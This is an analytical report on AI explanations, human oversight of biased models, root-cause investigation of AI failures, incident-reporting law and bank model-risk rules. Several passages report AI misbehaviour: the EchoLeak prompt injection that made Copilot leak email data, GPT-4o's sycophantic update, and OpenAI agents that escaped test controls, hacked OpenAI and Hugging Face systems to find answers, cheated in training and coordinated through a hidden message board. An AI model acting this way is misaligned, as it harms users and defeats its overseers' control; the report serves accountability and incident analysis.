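A biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, its heatmaps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, which have nothing to do with pneumonia. Clinicians could in principle have seen that the highlighted areas were outside the lungs and ignored the prediction, but some still diagnosed pneumonia in patients who didn't have it.

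Heatmaps produced a gain of about two points with the biased models, but the margin of error runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the experiment doesn't prove that they are useless against bias. Even a gain of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians worse off than with no AI. Regulators had been relying on explanations to guard against bias. The US Food and Drug Administration had asked developers to make their models' logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians could review it.

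A heatmap is also a poor explanation for this purpose, since it shows which pixels were important but not what the model inferred from them. The statement "This patient is over 80" would have been much easier to question than a bright patch on a collarbone.

### Reasons written by language models

Language models can write that sentence, and their explanations are certainly easier to read. In Khanna, Wang and colleagues, in *AI Transparency Paradox*, 257 medical students in China diagnosed 15 cases each with advice from GPT-4, which was right 73.4% of the time. Adding an explanation to the advice raised the students' accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when GPT-4 was right and lowered it by 4.6 when GPT-4 was wrong. The overall effect is

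$$0.734 \times 4.3 - 0.266 \times 4.6 \approx 1.9$$

(Khanna and colleagues give the net gain as 3.2 points, but that is roughly the first term alone.)

Current models are right more often than GPT-4 was. If explanations still helped as much when the model was right and hurt as much when it was wrong, the net gain from explanations would be about 3.9 points for a model that was right 95% of the time. Explanations therefore look better on average as models improve. But an institution employs an overseer mainly for the cases the model gets wrong, and she would still do worse on those with the explanation than without it. A regulator who wants the most accurate decisions overall could reasonably ask for written reasons, but one who wants a human check on the AI should be wary of them.

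The effect was largest for students who were least sure of the diagnosis beforehand. Their accuracy rose by 13.8 points when the explained advice was right and fell by 14.4 when it was wrong. Khanna and colleagues suggest giving explanations only when the AI is confident enough. This would remove some misleading explanations, but the AI would still give them when it was confident and wrong.

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) describes a field experiment. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 experts and 156 other screeners assessed 48 entries to a global health competition. Some worked alone, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail each entry, and some also saw its written reasons. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, which appears to describe a later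 version of this study, reports that both kinds of AI help made people more likely to follow the recommendations. The written reasons had a larger effect, especially when the AI recommended rejection, so people rejected more entries that they should have passed.

If loan officers reacted in the same way, written reasons would lead to more wrongful refusals, which lenders rarely discover.

Digital Health Insights (2026) reports similar concerns from a study published in Nature Medicine in August. Family doctors and laypeople judged pictures of skin lesions, and some participants saw explanations written by a language model. In some situations, the explanations did more harm than good.

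### Noticing discrimination and following it anyway

These experiments mostly treat a wrong decision as a failure to notice something. The problem was much harder to miss in an experiment run by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 bank and human resources staff in Italy and Germany. Each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs for a loan or a job. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or played a game about repaying money, and the staff earned more if they chose someone who had done well.

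One group had no AI, a second had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and somewhat favoured Germans. The screen showed how each characteristic counted, so a man might have two plus signs beside his gender and a woman two minus signs. The experimenters told the third group that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate.

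The staff followed the generic AI as often as the fair one. Those without AI tended to favour women, while those with the generic AI favoured men. Even when the AI rated one applicant clearly higher, the staff chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, so they weren't deferring to it blindly.

Everyone who had an AI also saw its explanations, so the experiment can't show whether the staff would have discriminated more without them. But the AI's discrimination still influenced professionals when it was plainly displayed and they were given a warning. Their pay may be part of the reason, since most would have earned more by following either AI every time. In later interviews and workshops with 13 of them, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

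The EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the Commission, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. This is a problem for Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires providers to make systems that overseers can understand and overrule. An overseer may understand that a score penalises women but have no instruction or no incentive to reject it. A bank that wants its staff to overrule such scores should tell them so, and shouldn't reward them for accepting the scores. Testing the model for discrimination before staff use it would be better still.

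### What an applicant can do with reasons

None of these experiments put people in the position of the refused applicant. She is unlikely to defer to the lender's model as a tired loan officer might, because she wants the decision overturned. Suppose the file wrongly records her income as £3,000, and both she and the officer read that low income added 25 points to her score. The officer checks the file, finds the low figure and has more reason to trust the score, while the applicant can tell that something is wrong because she knows what she earns.

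Kyle Behm's father and the people who challenged Australia's welfare debts did use information in this way, but Behm's father had legal training and the others had help from campaigners. People who write about explanations also naturally choose cases in which somebody fought back, so a regulator can't use these stories to estimate what share of ordinary applicants would challenge a decision after reading a letter.

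Haag's poor result for counterfactuals is weak evidence against sending them to applicants, because the experiments he combined tested whether counterfactuals help people pick the right answer, while an applicant wants to know what to change. Haag also cites work by Kuhl and colleagues as a sign that counterfactuals can help with tasks where people explore and learn. In a study from the medical imaging review, 118 people without medical expertise found counterfactual images easier to understand than LIME and trusted them more.

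An applicant who objects still needs someone to review her case again, and that reviewer has the same weaknesses as other overseers. The apartment experiments suggest two ways to help. The reviewer could assess the application before seeing the model's score, as people did in the third experiment. The applicant's objection could also work like the note about unusual layouts. An objection such as "My income was £30,000, and here are my payslips" directs the reviewer to the one figure that matters. If so, giving applicants reasons would improve human review, even though giving reviewers the same reasons often doesn't. Nobody in these studies tested that combination, but a lender could do so fairly cheaply.

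### Explanations that only reassure

People's opinions of an explanation are a bad guide to whether it helps them. In the beer review task, 70% of people who saw the best explanations, which a person had written, found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence, but the first group was not significantly more accurate. In 2025 Shymanski and colleagues found that users were as satisfied with explanations that gave no real information as with ones they could act on.

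This supports part of Wasserman Rozen and colleagues' worry that a right to explanation could pacify people. A lender that surveyed refused applicants might find that they liked its letters and conclude that it was treating them well. It would learn more by putting a known error into some invented files, giving volunteers different versions of the letter, and counting how many found the error. With real applicants, it could vary the wording at random and count the corrections, appeals and reversed refusals that followed. A regulator could ask for those counts, which would be much harder than survey results to improve with soothing language.

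### Whether everyone gets equally good reasons

If a language model writes the letters, some groups might get worse letters than others. Veldanda reports which groups got longer and fuller explanations, in addition to the overall differences in wording described earlier.

- Explanations for women were on average 17 words longer than those for men and made 1.25 more separate points, but were no more positive in tone.
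- Explanations for Muslims made 1.55 fewer separate points than those for Christians, and their wording was slightly harder to read.
- Differences by race and age were small and not statistically significant.

Veldanda made 25 comparisons of this kind, and four were statistically significant, when chance would produce about one. The religious comparison used only eight invented scenarios, which he put to all five models. These results justify further study, but they aren't good evidence that language models generally explain decisions worse to minorities. Software did all the scoring, so it's also unclear whether the people with fewer points would have found it harder to contest the decision.

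The choice of model made a bigger difference. Explanations from Qwen3 32B, an open Chinese model, differed in length by an average of 74 words within a pair, compared with about 13 for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Qwen3 sometimes gave one person several paragraphs and the other fewer than ten words. Veldanda told Qwen3 and one other model to ignore personal characteristics, or to explain equally well to everyone, but neither instruction significantly reduced the differences in length or tone.

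A lender can avoid most of this by limiting the model's role in writing the letter. It could use one template for every applicant, with the recorded income, the length of the credit history and the change that would have led to approval. The language model could then translate the letter or answer questions about it, and the lender could check that every applicant had received the same kinds of facts.

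## Explaining a decision and finding the cause of a failure

A lender could write an accurate letter to every refused applicant and still not know that its own records were wrong. In the earlier versions of the loan example, a faulty import understated the applicant's income. Suppose instead that her income really is low, but the lender's records show her long credit history as a short one. The lender had taken over a smaller bank and merged the two sets of customer records. Where a customer appeared in both, the merge kept the later opening date, so someone who had held an account for eleven years seemed to have held it for eight months. The error affected her and 400 other applicants.

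### What the letter leaves out

The model scores her at 80 and the lender refuses the loan. SHAP assigns 35 points to her short history, and the lender tells her that a long history would have been enough for approval. Both explanations are faithful to the model, and both identify the factor that was wrong. She knows how long she has banked there, so she complains. A loan officer corrects her file, the model rescores her at 30, and she gets the loan.

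The other 400 files are still wrong, and many of those people have no reason to complain. An applicant with an ordinary income scores 40 instead of 20, but 40 is still below the limit, so he gets his loan and no letter. Only people with low incomes are refused. Anyone who read their letters might decide that the model is too hard on poor people with short histories, and try to fix the wrong thing.

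To find the real cause, an investigator would have to do something like this:

1. Compare the applicant's file with the two older records it came from, and notice the conflicting dates.
2. Search the other customers' files for the same pattern, including the files of people who never complained.
3. Read the change log to find out when the merge ran, what rule it followed and who approved it.
4. Ask the staff why nobody noticed. The lender normally compares a sample of records before and after a merge, and this time the project team skipped the check to meet a deadline.
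5. Repair the 401 files, rescore the applications, and make the check compulsory.

None of these steps requires examining the inside of the neural network. A points table would also have given her 80, because it would have used the same wrong date. Explaining a decision means showing how the given inputs led to the output, while root-cause analysis also involves finding out where those inputs came from and who else they affected.

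The investigator also has to decide how far back to trace the cause. Correcting the merge rule would prevent this error from recurring. Restoring the check would catch other errors too, but a lender that lets deadlines override its checks will probably skip another one.

### Three kinds of cause

AI agents can fail in more places than a loan model can. Ezell and colleagues borrow the idea from aviation and other dangerous industries that an accident results from a chain of causes. They sort the causes of agent failures into three kinds. System factors are present wherever people use the agent. Contextual factors are specific to a task or setting. Cognitive errors are the agent's own mistakes, which system and contextual factors help cause.

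| Kind of cause | What it covers | Records that help to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | training data and feedback, training methods, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), and the software that connects the model to its tools | documentation, change logs, logs from each software component |
| Contextual factors | unclear or conflicting tasks, faulty tools, bad or malicious information | the user's request, the pages and files the agent read, each tool's version, state and errors |
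| Cognitive errors | overlooking something, misunderstanding it, choosing badly, or carrying out a good plan badly | the agent's written reasoning, its responses and its actions |

In one of their system examples, from May 2025, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. In a contextual example, a customer service agent normally looks up a person's past orders before giving advice, but gives generic advice when the order database limits how often the agent can use it. The customer sees only a poor answer, and the reason for it is in the tool's error log.

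Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" to describe observable behaviour, without implying that agents think as people do. Besides the agent's outputs and basic technical details, its written reasoning is the only record that can help identify all three kinds of cause, though it doesn't always reflect how the agent reached its decision.

Ezell and colleagues model their scheme on aviation's Human Factors Analysis and Classification System. Two of that system's four levels cover an organisation's general practices and its supervision of staff, but the three kinds of cause for agents include no separate category for either. In the loan example, the wrong date is a contextual factor, but the skipped check is a management failure, which an investigator using only the agent scheme might not think to ask about.

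### What outsiders could learn about EchoLeak

In 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, a security company, found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that can read a user's email. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, known as EchoLeak, after the researchers reported it.

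Ezell and colleagues used public information to investigate the causes of the Copilot failure. A malicious email had reached an inbox that Copilot could read, and the software around Copilot had failed to filter out the email or stop confidential data from leaving. But they couldn't tell whether Copilot had mistaken the email's hidden instructions for the user's own, or had recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway.

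The right repair depends on the cause. If Copilot confused the two sources, Microsoft might need to mark more clearly which text comes from the user. If Copilot recognised the attack and complied anyway, the model probably needs different training. To find out which happened, an investigator would need the full activity log, the model's written reasoning, and the change log for Copilot's defences. Without the change log, nobody outside Microsoft can judge whether the repair was adequate.

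Ezell and colleagues propose handling such sensitive records in two stages. An incident report would contain the exact version of the system, a description of the tools and a redacted log. The developer would keep the complete records and show them to investigators on request. In serious cases, the developer would also let investigators try to reproduce the failure by running the same version of the model with the same settings, perhaps on the developer's premises.

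### Changes that looked harmless one at a time

A complete log of every conversation would not have been enough to explain what went wrong with GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT in early 2025. On 25 April that year, OpenAI released an update that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. In a later account, which Ezell and colleagues quote, the company said it had made several changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI thought they "may have played a part in tipping the scales on sycophancy when combined".

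In the loan model, too, testing each factor separately would miss the 30 points that come from the combination. If OpenAI had made just three changes, it would have needed eight versions of the model to test every combination, each taking time and computing power to train.

If a user had asked the model why it praised his terrible business plan, it would presumably have listed the plan's merits. Only OpenAI had records of what it had changed, and even with those records it could only offer a hypothesis about the cause.

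### The agents that left their test environment

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for the answers to the test. This motive explains what they did, but a developer would need to know more to prevent it from happening again.

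OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) looks further back, to the training of the model that was mainly responsible. The company searched its records of a training run and found that the model had increasingly tried complicated ways of cheating, which training then reinforced. Some of the test's tasks may also have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident. The agents rarely gave up, and the ones that reasoned for longest did most of the damage.

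The agents were supposed to work separately, but they found a way to leave each other messages on a shared internal service. OpenAI believes this began as a side effect of training in which it let agents cooperate. The agents shared discoveries and adopted one another's goals through the messages.

The agents also made a cognitive error, in Ezell and colleagues' sense. Most of them already had the correct answers to their tasks, but they kept hacking because they had read that the test would also check how they had found those answers. OpenAI's own version of the test did not check this.

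OpenAI had also missed an earlier chance to stop them. One team noticed some of the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. In early July, the agents' activity crashed the shared service, but the leaders who handled the crash didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. The security team closed one route of attack and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the agents' messages. Testing resumed, and the agents had a new message board by 8 July, the day the team finished the rebuild. OpenAI had fixed the security holes it knew about before it understood what the agents were using the service for.

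The evidence about training is suggestive but not conclusive. OpenAI writes only that the reinforced cheating "may have contributed". The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes a stronger test, in which investigators remove part of the training data, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour changes.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, proposed that test as part of a broader plan. It had already documented 44 cases in which agents from large developers acted against their users' intentions. It wanted independent researchers to lead, or at least review, the investigation of the worst cases. According to The Decoder, those researchers would need to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months.

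Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They focused mostly on the period from 7 to 13 July, but the training runs had begun in May and June, so the published account of how training produced the behaviour rests mainly on OpenAI's own work. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company still had not disclosed everything.

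### Duties to keep logs and report incidents

Laws that require developers to report such incidents are new. In July 2025, only China and the EU had them for general-purpose AI (the models behind chatbots and most agents), according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California and New York have since passed their own.

| Rule | Who must report | Deadline | What the report must cover about causes |
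|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks | without undue delay | a root-cause analysis |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | providers of high-risk systems | 15 days, or less in the worst cases | any causal link to the AI system; an investigation follows |
| California's SB 53 | developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | a short description of the incident |
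| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | large developers of frontier models | 72 hours | a short description of the incident |

**General-purpose models**

Article 55 of the AI Act, which already applies, requires providers to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents and possible corrective measures, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The details are in the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply. The final Code, published in July 2025, requires signatories to report the chain of events and a root-cause analysis. The analysis must describe the outputs that led to the incident and what contributed to them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed.

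This is close to what Ezell and colleagues want. They objected to the third draft, which had similar wording, because the EU had not explained how to do a root-cause analysis or what information to base it on. Two developers could therefore investigate the same kind of failure in quite different depth, making their reports hard for the EU to compare.

The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The July amendments to the Act strengthened its role. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Office now has sole charge of AI systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model, and receives serious incident reports about them.

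OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act covered this incident but may not cover future ones. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has since questioned both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

American law was less demanding. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue that the same incident shows the United States needs better rules on sharing information. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI disclosed five days later that they were its own. California's law mostly covers incidents that injure or kill people or make a catastrophe more likely, so it may not apply to an agent that steals test answers.

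**High-risk systems**

The lender's model counts as a high-risk system under the AI Act, so from December 2027 Article 12 will require it to record events automatically throughout its lifetime.

The log would probably not reveal the faulty merge, because the error occurred in the customer database before the AI system ran. It would correctly show that the model received a credit history of eight months and returned a score of 80. The lender would need to keep a change log for the database too, but Article 12 covers only the AI system.

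artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* sets out what a provider must do after a serious incident. It must report within 15 days of learning of the incident, within 10 if somebody died, and within two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It can send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and correct the problem.

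Article 73 also protects evidence by requiring the provider to tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. OpenAI's rebuild, which erased the agents' messages, shows why the rule is sensible, although Article 73 would not have applied to models in internal testing.

It is unclear whether Article 73 already binds anyone, because it depends on a definition of "high-risk" that the EU has postponed. The same is true of the right to an explanation in Article 86. The Commission issued draft guidance and a reporting template for Article 73 and took comments until 7 November 2025. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance* expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026.

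It is also not obvious that the merge would count as a serious incident. The Act's definition includes breaches of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, and a refused applicant could argue that the lender had broken the GDPR's duty to keep personal data accurate. The lender could reply that its AI system had worked perfectly. Article 73 also creates a practical problem if the lender bought the model, because it puts the duty to investigate on the vendor, which has never seen the customer database.

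### Who controls the account

Even if the lender finds the faulty merge, it can choose how to describe it, and an applicant cannot check the description. Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022), in *Reclaiming transparency*, think this is the basic weakness of relying on explanations. They distinguish disclosure, in which outsiders see the documents, from communication, in which an institution describes what it keeps hidden. An explanation is communication, so the institution under scrutiny controls it.

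Their example from outside AI is the European Central Bank. Under pressure to be more open, the bank argued that transparency meant structuring information so that the public could understand it. It resisted releasing the raw material, so people got the bank's own account of its reasons.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows what can happen when nobody outside an institution can see an algorithm's inputs. Tax authorities used a learning algorithm to help assess benefits, and it disproportionately flagged people with a migration background. Wrongly accused families went bankrupt, and thousands of children ended up in foster care. When victims challenged the system, they were told that officials could not access its inputs. The Netherlands Court of Auditors also found that ministries that had outsourced their algorithms knew little about them and referred questions to the supplier.

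Busuioc and colleagues accept that most citizens could not understand raw data or code. They still want it released so that journalists, researchers and campaigners can act as "fire alarms" and alert regulators. Without this access, regulators mostly learn of failures from the firms that caused them.

They were writing about the Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, which gave people harmed by a system no way to complain to the authorities. Article 85 of the final Act lets people complain, so that part of the criticism is out of date. The rest still applies to the merge. A refused applicant can complain about her own record, but she doesn't know that there are 400 others, and serious incident reports still come from the companies involved.

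Full disclosure would go too far in this case, though. To show the public how the merge went wrong in every file, the lender would have to release the financial records of 401 people, which others could use for their own purposes. The lender could publish the merge rule, the date it ran and the fact that staff skipped a check, since none of these contain personal data about applicants.

### Access for regulators only

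An authority can inspect the 401 files without publishing them. Söderlund (2025), in *High-risk AI transparency?*, calls this "qualified transparency", a term from the legal scholar Frank Pasquale. A trusted body sees everything it needs, including trade secrets, and has a legal duty to keep it confidential.

She argues that the AI Act largely adopts this model. National market surveillance authorities, which check products already on sale, can inspect premises without warning, read all the documentation that the Act requires for high-risk systems, and see the data that developers used to train and test those systems. If that isn't enough to judge whether a system complies, they can ask for the source code. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as data protection authorities, can read the documentation and ask for further tests. Under Article 78, all of them must respect confidentiality.

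These powers would be enough to check most of what a provider says about its system, but Söderlund questions whether authorities will use them. Authorities choose when to intervene and have many systems to watch, and governments underfunded the similar bodies that enforce the GDPR. More than 60% of EU firms that look for computing specialists struggle to find them, and regulators recruit from the same pool. Most providers of stand-alone high-risk systems can also assess their own compliance before selling the systems, so an authority may first look at a system only after something has gone wrong.

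Another problem with confidential access is that the public must trust the regulator instead of the firm. Söderlund recounts Pasquale's example of the US Federal Trade Commission, which investigated whether Google favoured its own services in its search results. The agency closed the case with a short statement, despite an internal recommendation to sue. Outsiders could not tell whether the decision was sound. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion over similar allegations.

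### What aviation keeps secret

Air accident investigators need to hear from the people who made the mistakes. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty behind international aviation rules, the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. The annex also restricts the release of witness statements and cockpit voice recordings. In the United States, a person suing for damages can't use the safety board's conclusions about the cause as evidence.

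American pilots have similar protection for mistakes that don't end in an accident. They can report their own errors to a confidential system run by NASA, which removes their names before sharing the reports. If a violation was unintentional and the pilot reports it within ten days, the aviation regulator usually imposes no penalty.

In the loan example, the project manager who skipped the check knows more about the cause than any log records. She is more likely to admit that she did it to meet a deadline if her statement can't get her dismissed or be used in a lawsuit. For AI, the EU has taken only a small step toward this kind of protection. The Commission says that a company doesn't admit wrongdoing by reporting a serious incident, as act legal notes, but this offers the employee little reassurance.

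Protecting witnesses may also protect the firm from the people it harmed, which is an objection to the practice. Aviation partly avoids this problem by treating witness statements differently from facts. A victim's family can't use the safety board's conclusions in a damages suit, but it can still gather its own evidence. Likewise, an applicant who lost a house because of the faulty merge should be able to get her file and the relevant part of the change log through a court, even if the manager's interview stays private.

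Aviation also differs from AI in that an independent body investigates a plane crash, whereas under Article 73 providers investigate their own systems. Secrecy is much easier to justify in aviation because the investigators have no stake in the result.

### What the public needs to see

Aviation authorities protect the evidence they gather, but under Annex 13 the country that investigates an accident must publish its final report so that airlines and manufacturers elsewhere can learn from it. Article 73 does not require publication. An authority that receives a report must tell the Commission, but nobody has to tell other lenders that a certain way of merging records gives people false credit histories. Lenders that use the same software may each have to discover the fault separately.

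Ezell and colleagues see this danger in their own proposal to give investigators confidential access. They warn that regulators may lack the expertise to analyse incidents in depth, and that there are few ways to turn private findings into public accountability. They suggest releasing part of the incident data or reporting regularly on trends. California will start reporting on trends in 2027, when its emergency services office begins publishing anonymised annual summaries. These can show that a type of failure is becoming more common, but they will probably lack the detail needed to check whether a particular company fixed its problem.

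The Hugging Face investigation offers a more useful precedent. OpenAI could remove sensitive material from METR's report, but METR stated that the company had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where METR noted otherwise. Readers could not see what was missing, but an outside organization had told them whether it mattered. A regulator could require the same statement in every published summary of a serious incident.

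The lender should tell the other 400 applicants that their records were wrong, whether or not it refused them, because the same false date could count against them the next time they apply.

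## How much explanation each use should require

The faulty merge deserved a full investigation because people missed out on loans as a result. Few people would want the same effort when an office chatbot misquotes the holiday policy. Many regulators have therefore taken a middle position, requiring more or less explanation depending on how an institution uses a system. Financial supervisors have developed this position furthest because they already had rules on model risk management, the checks that banks and insurers run on their models.

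### Three steps for choosing

Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, set out a general method:

1. Describe the context: who will receive the explanation, how people will use the system, how much harm it could do, and what the law requires.
2. See which technical tools are available, such as methods that alter the inputs, or hybrid systems that combine a learned model with written rules.
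3. Choose how much to explain about the system as a whole and about single outputs, given what the explanations would cost.

One example is a partly self-driving car. The driver just needs a warning that the car hasn't noticed a cyclist, so that she can brake. She wouldn't have time to use a detailed record of the software's decisions. If the car hits the cyclist, investigators need that record to find out why it didn't slow down, because engineers couldn't debug the car from the driver's warning.

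Beaudouin and colleagues count seven kinds of cost in providing explanations, and think explanations are socially useful only when their total benefits exceed their costs. This test is sensible for choosing between two forms of explanation, but riskier for deciding whether a refused loan applicant gets one at all, because the lender would probably do the calculation, and it bears most of the costs while the applicant gets most of the benefits.

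### The BIS proposals

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, writing in their own capacity and not stating BIS policy, apply similar reasoning to banks and insurers. Since explainability is a matter of degree, a supervisor has to decide how much is enough. They suggest using the risk tiers that banks already assign to their models. The highest standards would normally apply where a bank is likely to have to explain its decisions to customers or regulators, or where a wrong output could do serious financial damage.

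The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) issued guidance along these lines in July 2025. As Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise it, auditors and supervisors should get more technical detail than policyholders. An insurer might tell a customer that her driving history had a 40% impact on her premium, her type of vehicle 30% and her location 20%. These percentages are easy to read, but like other feature attributions they don't show what she would pay with a different car.

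Before a bank used a complex model, its developers would have to justify choosing it over a simpler one. They could do this by comparing the two models' performance in scenarios with very different inputs. The lender in the loan example could not justify its neural network this way, because a four-line points table gives exactly the same scores.

The most controversial proposal is a waiver. A bank could use a model that doesn't fully meet the explainability standard if it performed "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. The shortfall would have to be limited, and the supervisor would consider how risky the use was. In return, the bank would have to accept safeguards such as:

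- frequent tests, some of them by outsiders, of whether outputs stay consistent as conditions vary;
- continuing checks on the model's outputs;
- tighter control of data and more human oversight;
- circuit breakers, which automatically stop the model in extreme or unexpected situations;
- for uses that could seriously harm customers or the bank, readiness to withdraw the model as soon as a relevant flaw appears.

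Like Rudin's stricter rule, the waiver would not allow an opaque model that merely equals a readable one. But a bank would need the waiver only if its model missed the standard, and an opaque model with sufficiently informative post-hoc explanations might meet it. It's also unclear how anyone would measure the shortfall. CDBF's *Explainability of an AI system*, a Swiss commentary on the proposals, advises caution about that part. Consistency is a limited safeguard too, because the loan applicant would score 80 every time with the wrong date in her file.

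The IAIS guidance includes an option that avoids some of these problems. An insurer can keep a traditional model for its decisions and use the complex model only to challenge and fine-tune the traditional one. Similarly, the lender's staff could learn from its network that a low income and a short history matter more in combination, and add a line for this to the points table.

### Models that a bank buys

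Many firms don't build their own AI. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 UK survey in which half of the responding financial firms only partly understood the AI they used, because they relied on models from other companies.

CBUAE's *Model Governance*, part of the United Arab Emirates central bank's standards, forbids a bank to consider a third party's methodology fit for purpose unless the bank fully understands it. A bank whose staff lack the skills to manage a complex model should simplify or replace it. American guidance from 2011 instead let banks adapt their validation, for example by changing the inputs to see how the outputs respond, or by comparing the model with others. Japan's guidance accepts validation based on the best available information.

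Read literally, the Emirati rule would exclude every large language model, since even the developers don't fully understand them. A bank might reply that it understands the methodology, meaning how the vendor built and tested the model, even if it doesn't understand how the model produces each output. The rule gives banks a good reason to demand information from vendors. The American approach lets a bank use a product that has worked well, but the bank may not know when the product will stop working.

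### What supervisors have changed since

American regulators replaced the 2011 guidance on 17 April 2026. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, also withdrew a handbook that the BIS paper had used as a template. In that handbook, the OCC had told banks to determine whether a hard-to-evaluate model was explainable enough for its use.

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the joint text that replaced it, mentions interpretability measures only as one option for checking a model's design, alongside comparisons with other models. Under the guidance, banks should still understand a vendor's model and monitor its results. But the guidance is mainly for banks with over $30 billion in assets, excludes generative and agentic AI, and is not enforceable. Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for ignoring it, though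 they can still act against illegal or unsafe practices. The OCC has announced that the agencies will ask for information about banks' use of AI, including the kinds the guidance excludes.

Canada has taken the opposite approach. When the BIS paper cited *Guideline E-23*, from the financial regulator OSFI, only a draft was available. The final version takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers all federally regulated financial institutions. Under the guideline, explainability requirements may vary with a model's purpose, autonomy and effect on customers, and with the law. During the consultation, firms asked how the rules would treat black-box models from vendors, and vendors that won't share their documentation. In the letter published with the final text, also titled *Guideline E-23*, Munipalle replied that OSFI had made no exception for either.

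Britain's bank supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), has kept the principles in its *SS1/23* (2023), which apply to banks, building societies and some investment firms that have permission to calculate capital requirements with their own models. Since April 2026, PRA's *LIAF01/26* (2026) has also required these firms to assess their management of stress-test models against the principles. Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) records that firms thought this approach left them enough room to innovate.

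Singapore's new AI risk-management guidelines take effect in October 2027. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reports that they apply to all financial institutions and all AI technologies, in proportion to risk. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) adds that firms are accountable for AI that other companies develop or operate for them.

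### Four uses at one bank

The table applies this approach to an imaginary bank. Its entries are one reasonable reading of the guidance, not any supervisor's official list.

| Use | Who needs what explanation | Evidence that it is fit for purpose | What compensates for a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal chatbot | staff: the passages behind an answer | test questions with known answers | staff check the passages; no access to customer files |
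| Fraud alerts | customer: that the bank stopped a payment, and how to release it; investigator: what looked unusual | share of frauds caught, and of honest payments stopped | quick release of honest payments |
| Consumer credit | applicant: the reasons and the figures used; bank's reviewers: how the model weighs each factor | accuracy compared with a points table, including for different groups; data checks | a fresh human review, or a readable model |
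| Bank capital | directors and supervisor: the model's assumptions, limits and behaviour in a recession | predicted losses compared with actual ones, including in bad years | a minimum capital figure; limits on which loans the model covers |

**The internal chatbot**

Suppose staff use the chatbot to look up the bank's policies. Software finds documents on the topic and a language model answers from them, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. If the chatbot also shows the relevant passage, an employee can check the answer without knowing how the model produced it.

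CDBF agrees that internal chatbots need less transparency than systems that affect customers, but supervisors' rules for these chatbots vary considerably. The American guidance doesn't cover them, while Canadian banks can give them a low risk rating. Read literally, the Emirati rule could prohibit using a chatbot even to look up holiday policy.

**Fraud alerts**

Suppose 1,000 of every million card payments are fraudulent. The system stops 900 of them, but also 5,000 honest payments. The share of alerts that are right is

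$$\frac{900}{900 + 5{,}000} \approx 15\%$$

This may be acceptable if customers can release a payment by tapping a button. The bank needn't tell them its exact thresholds.

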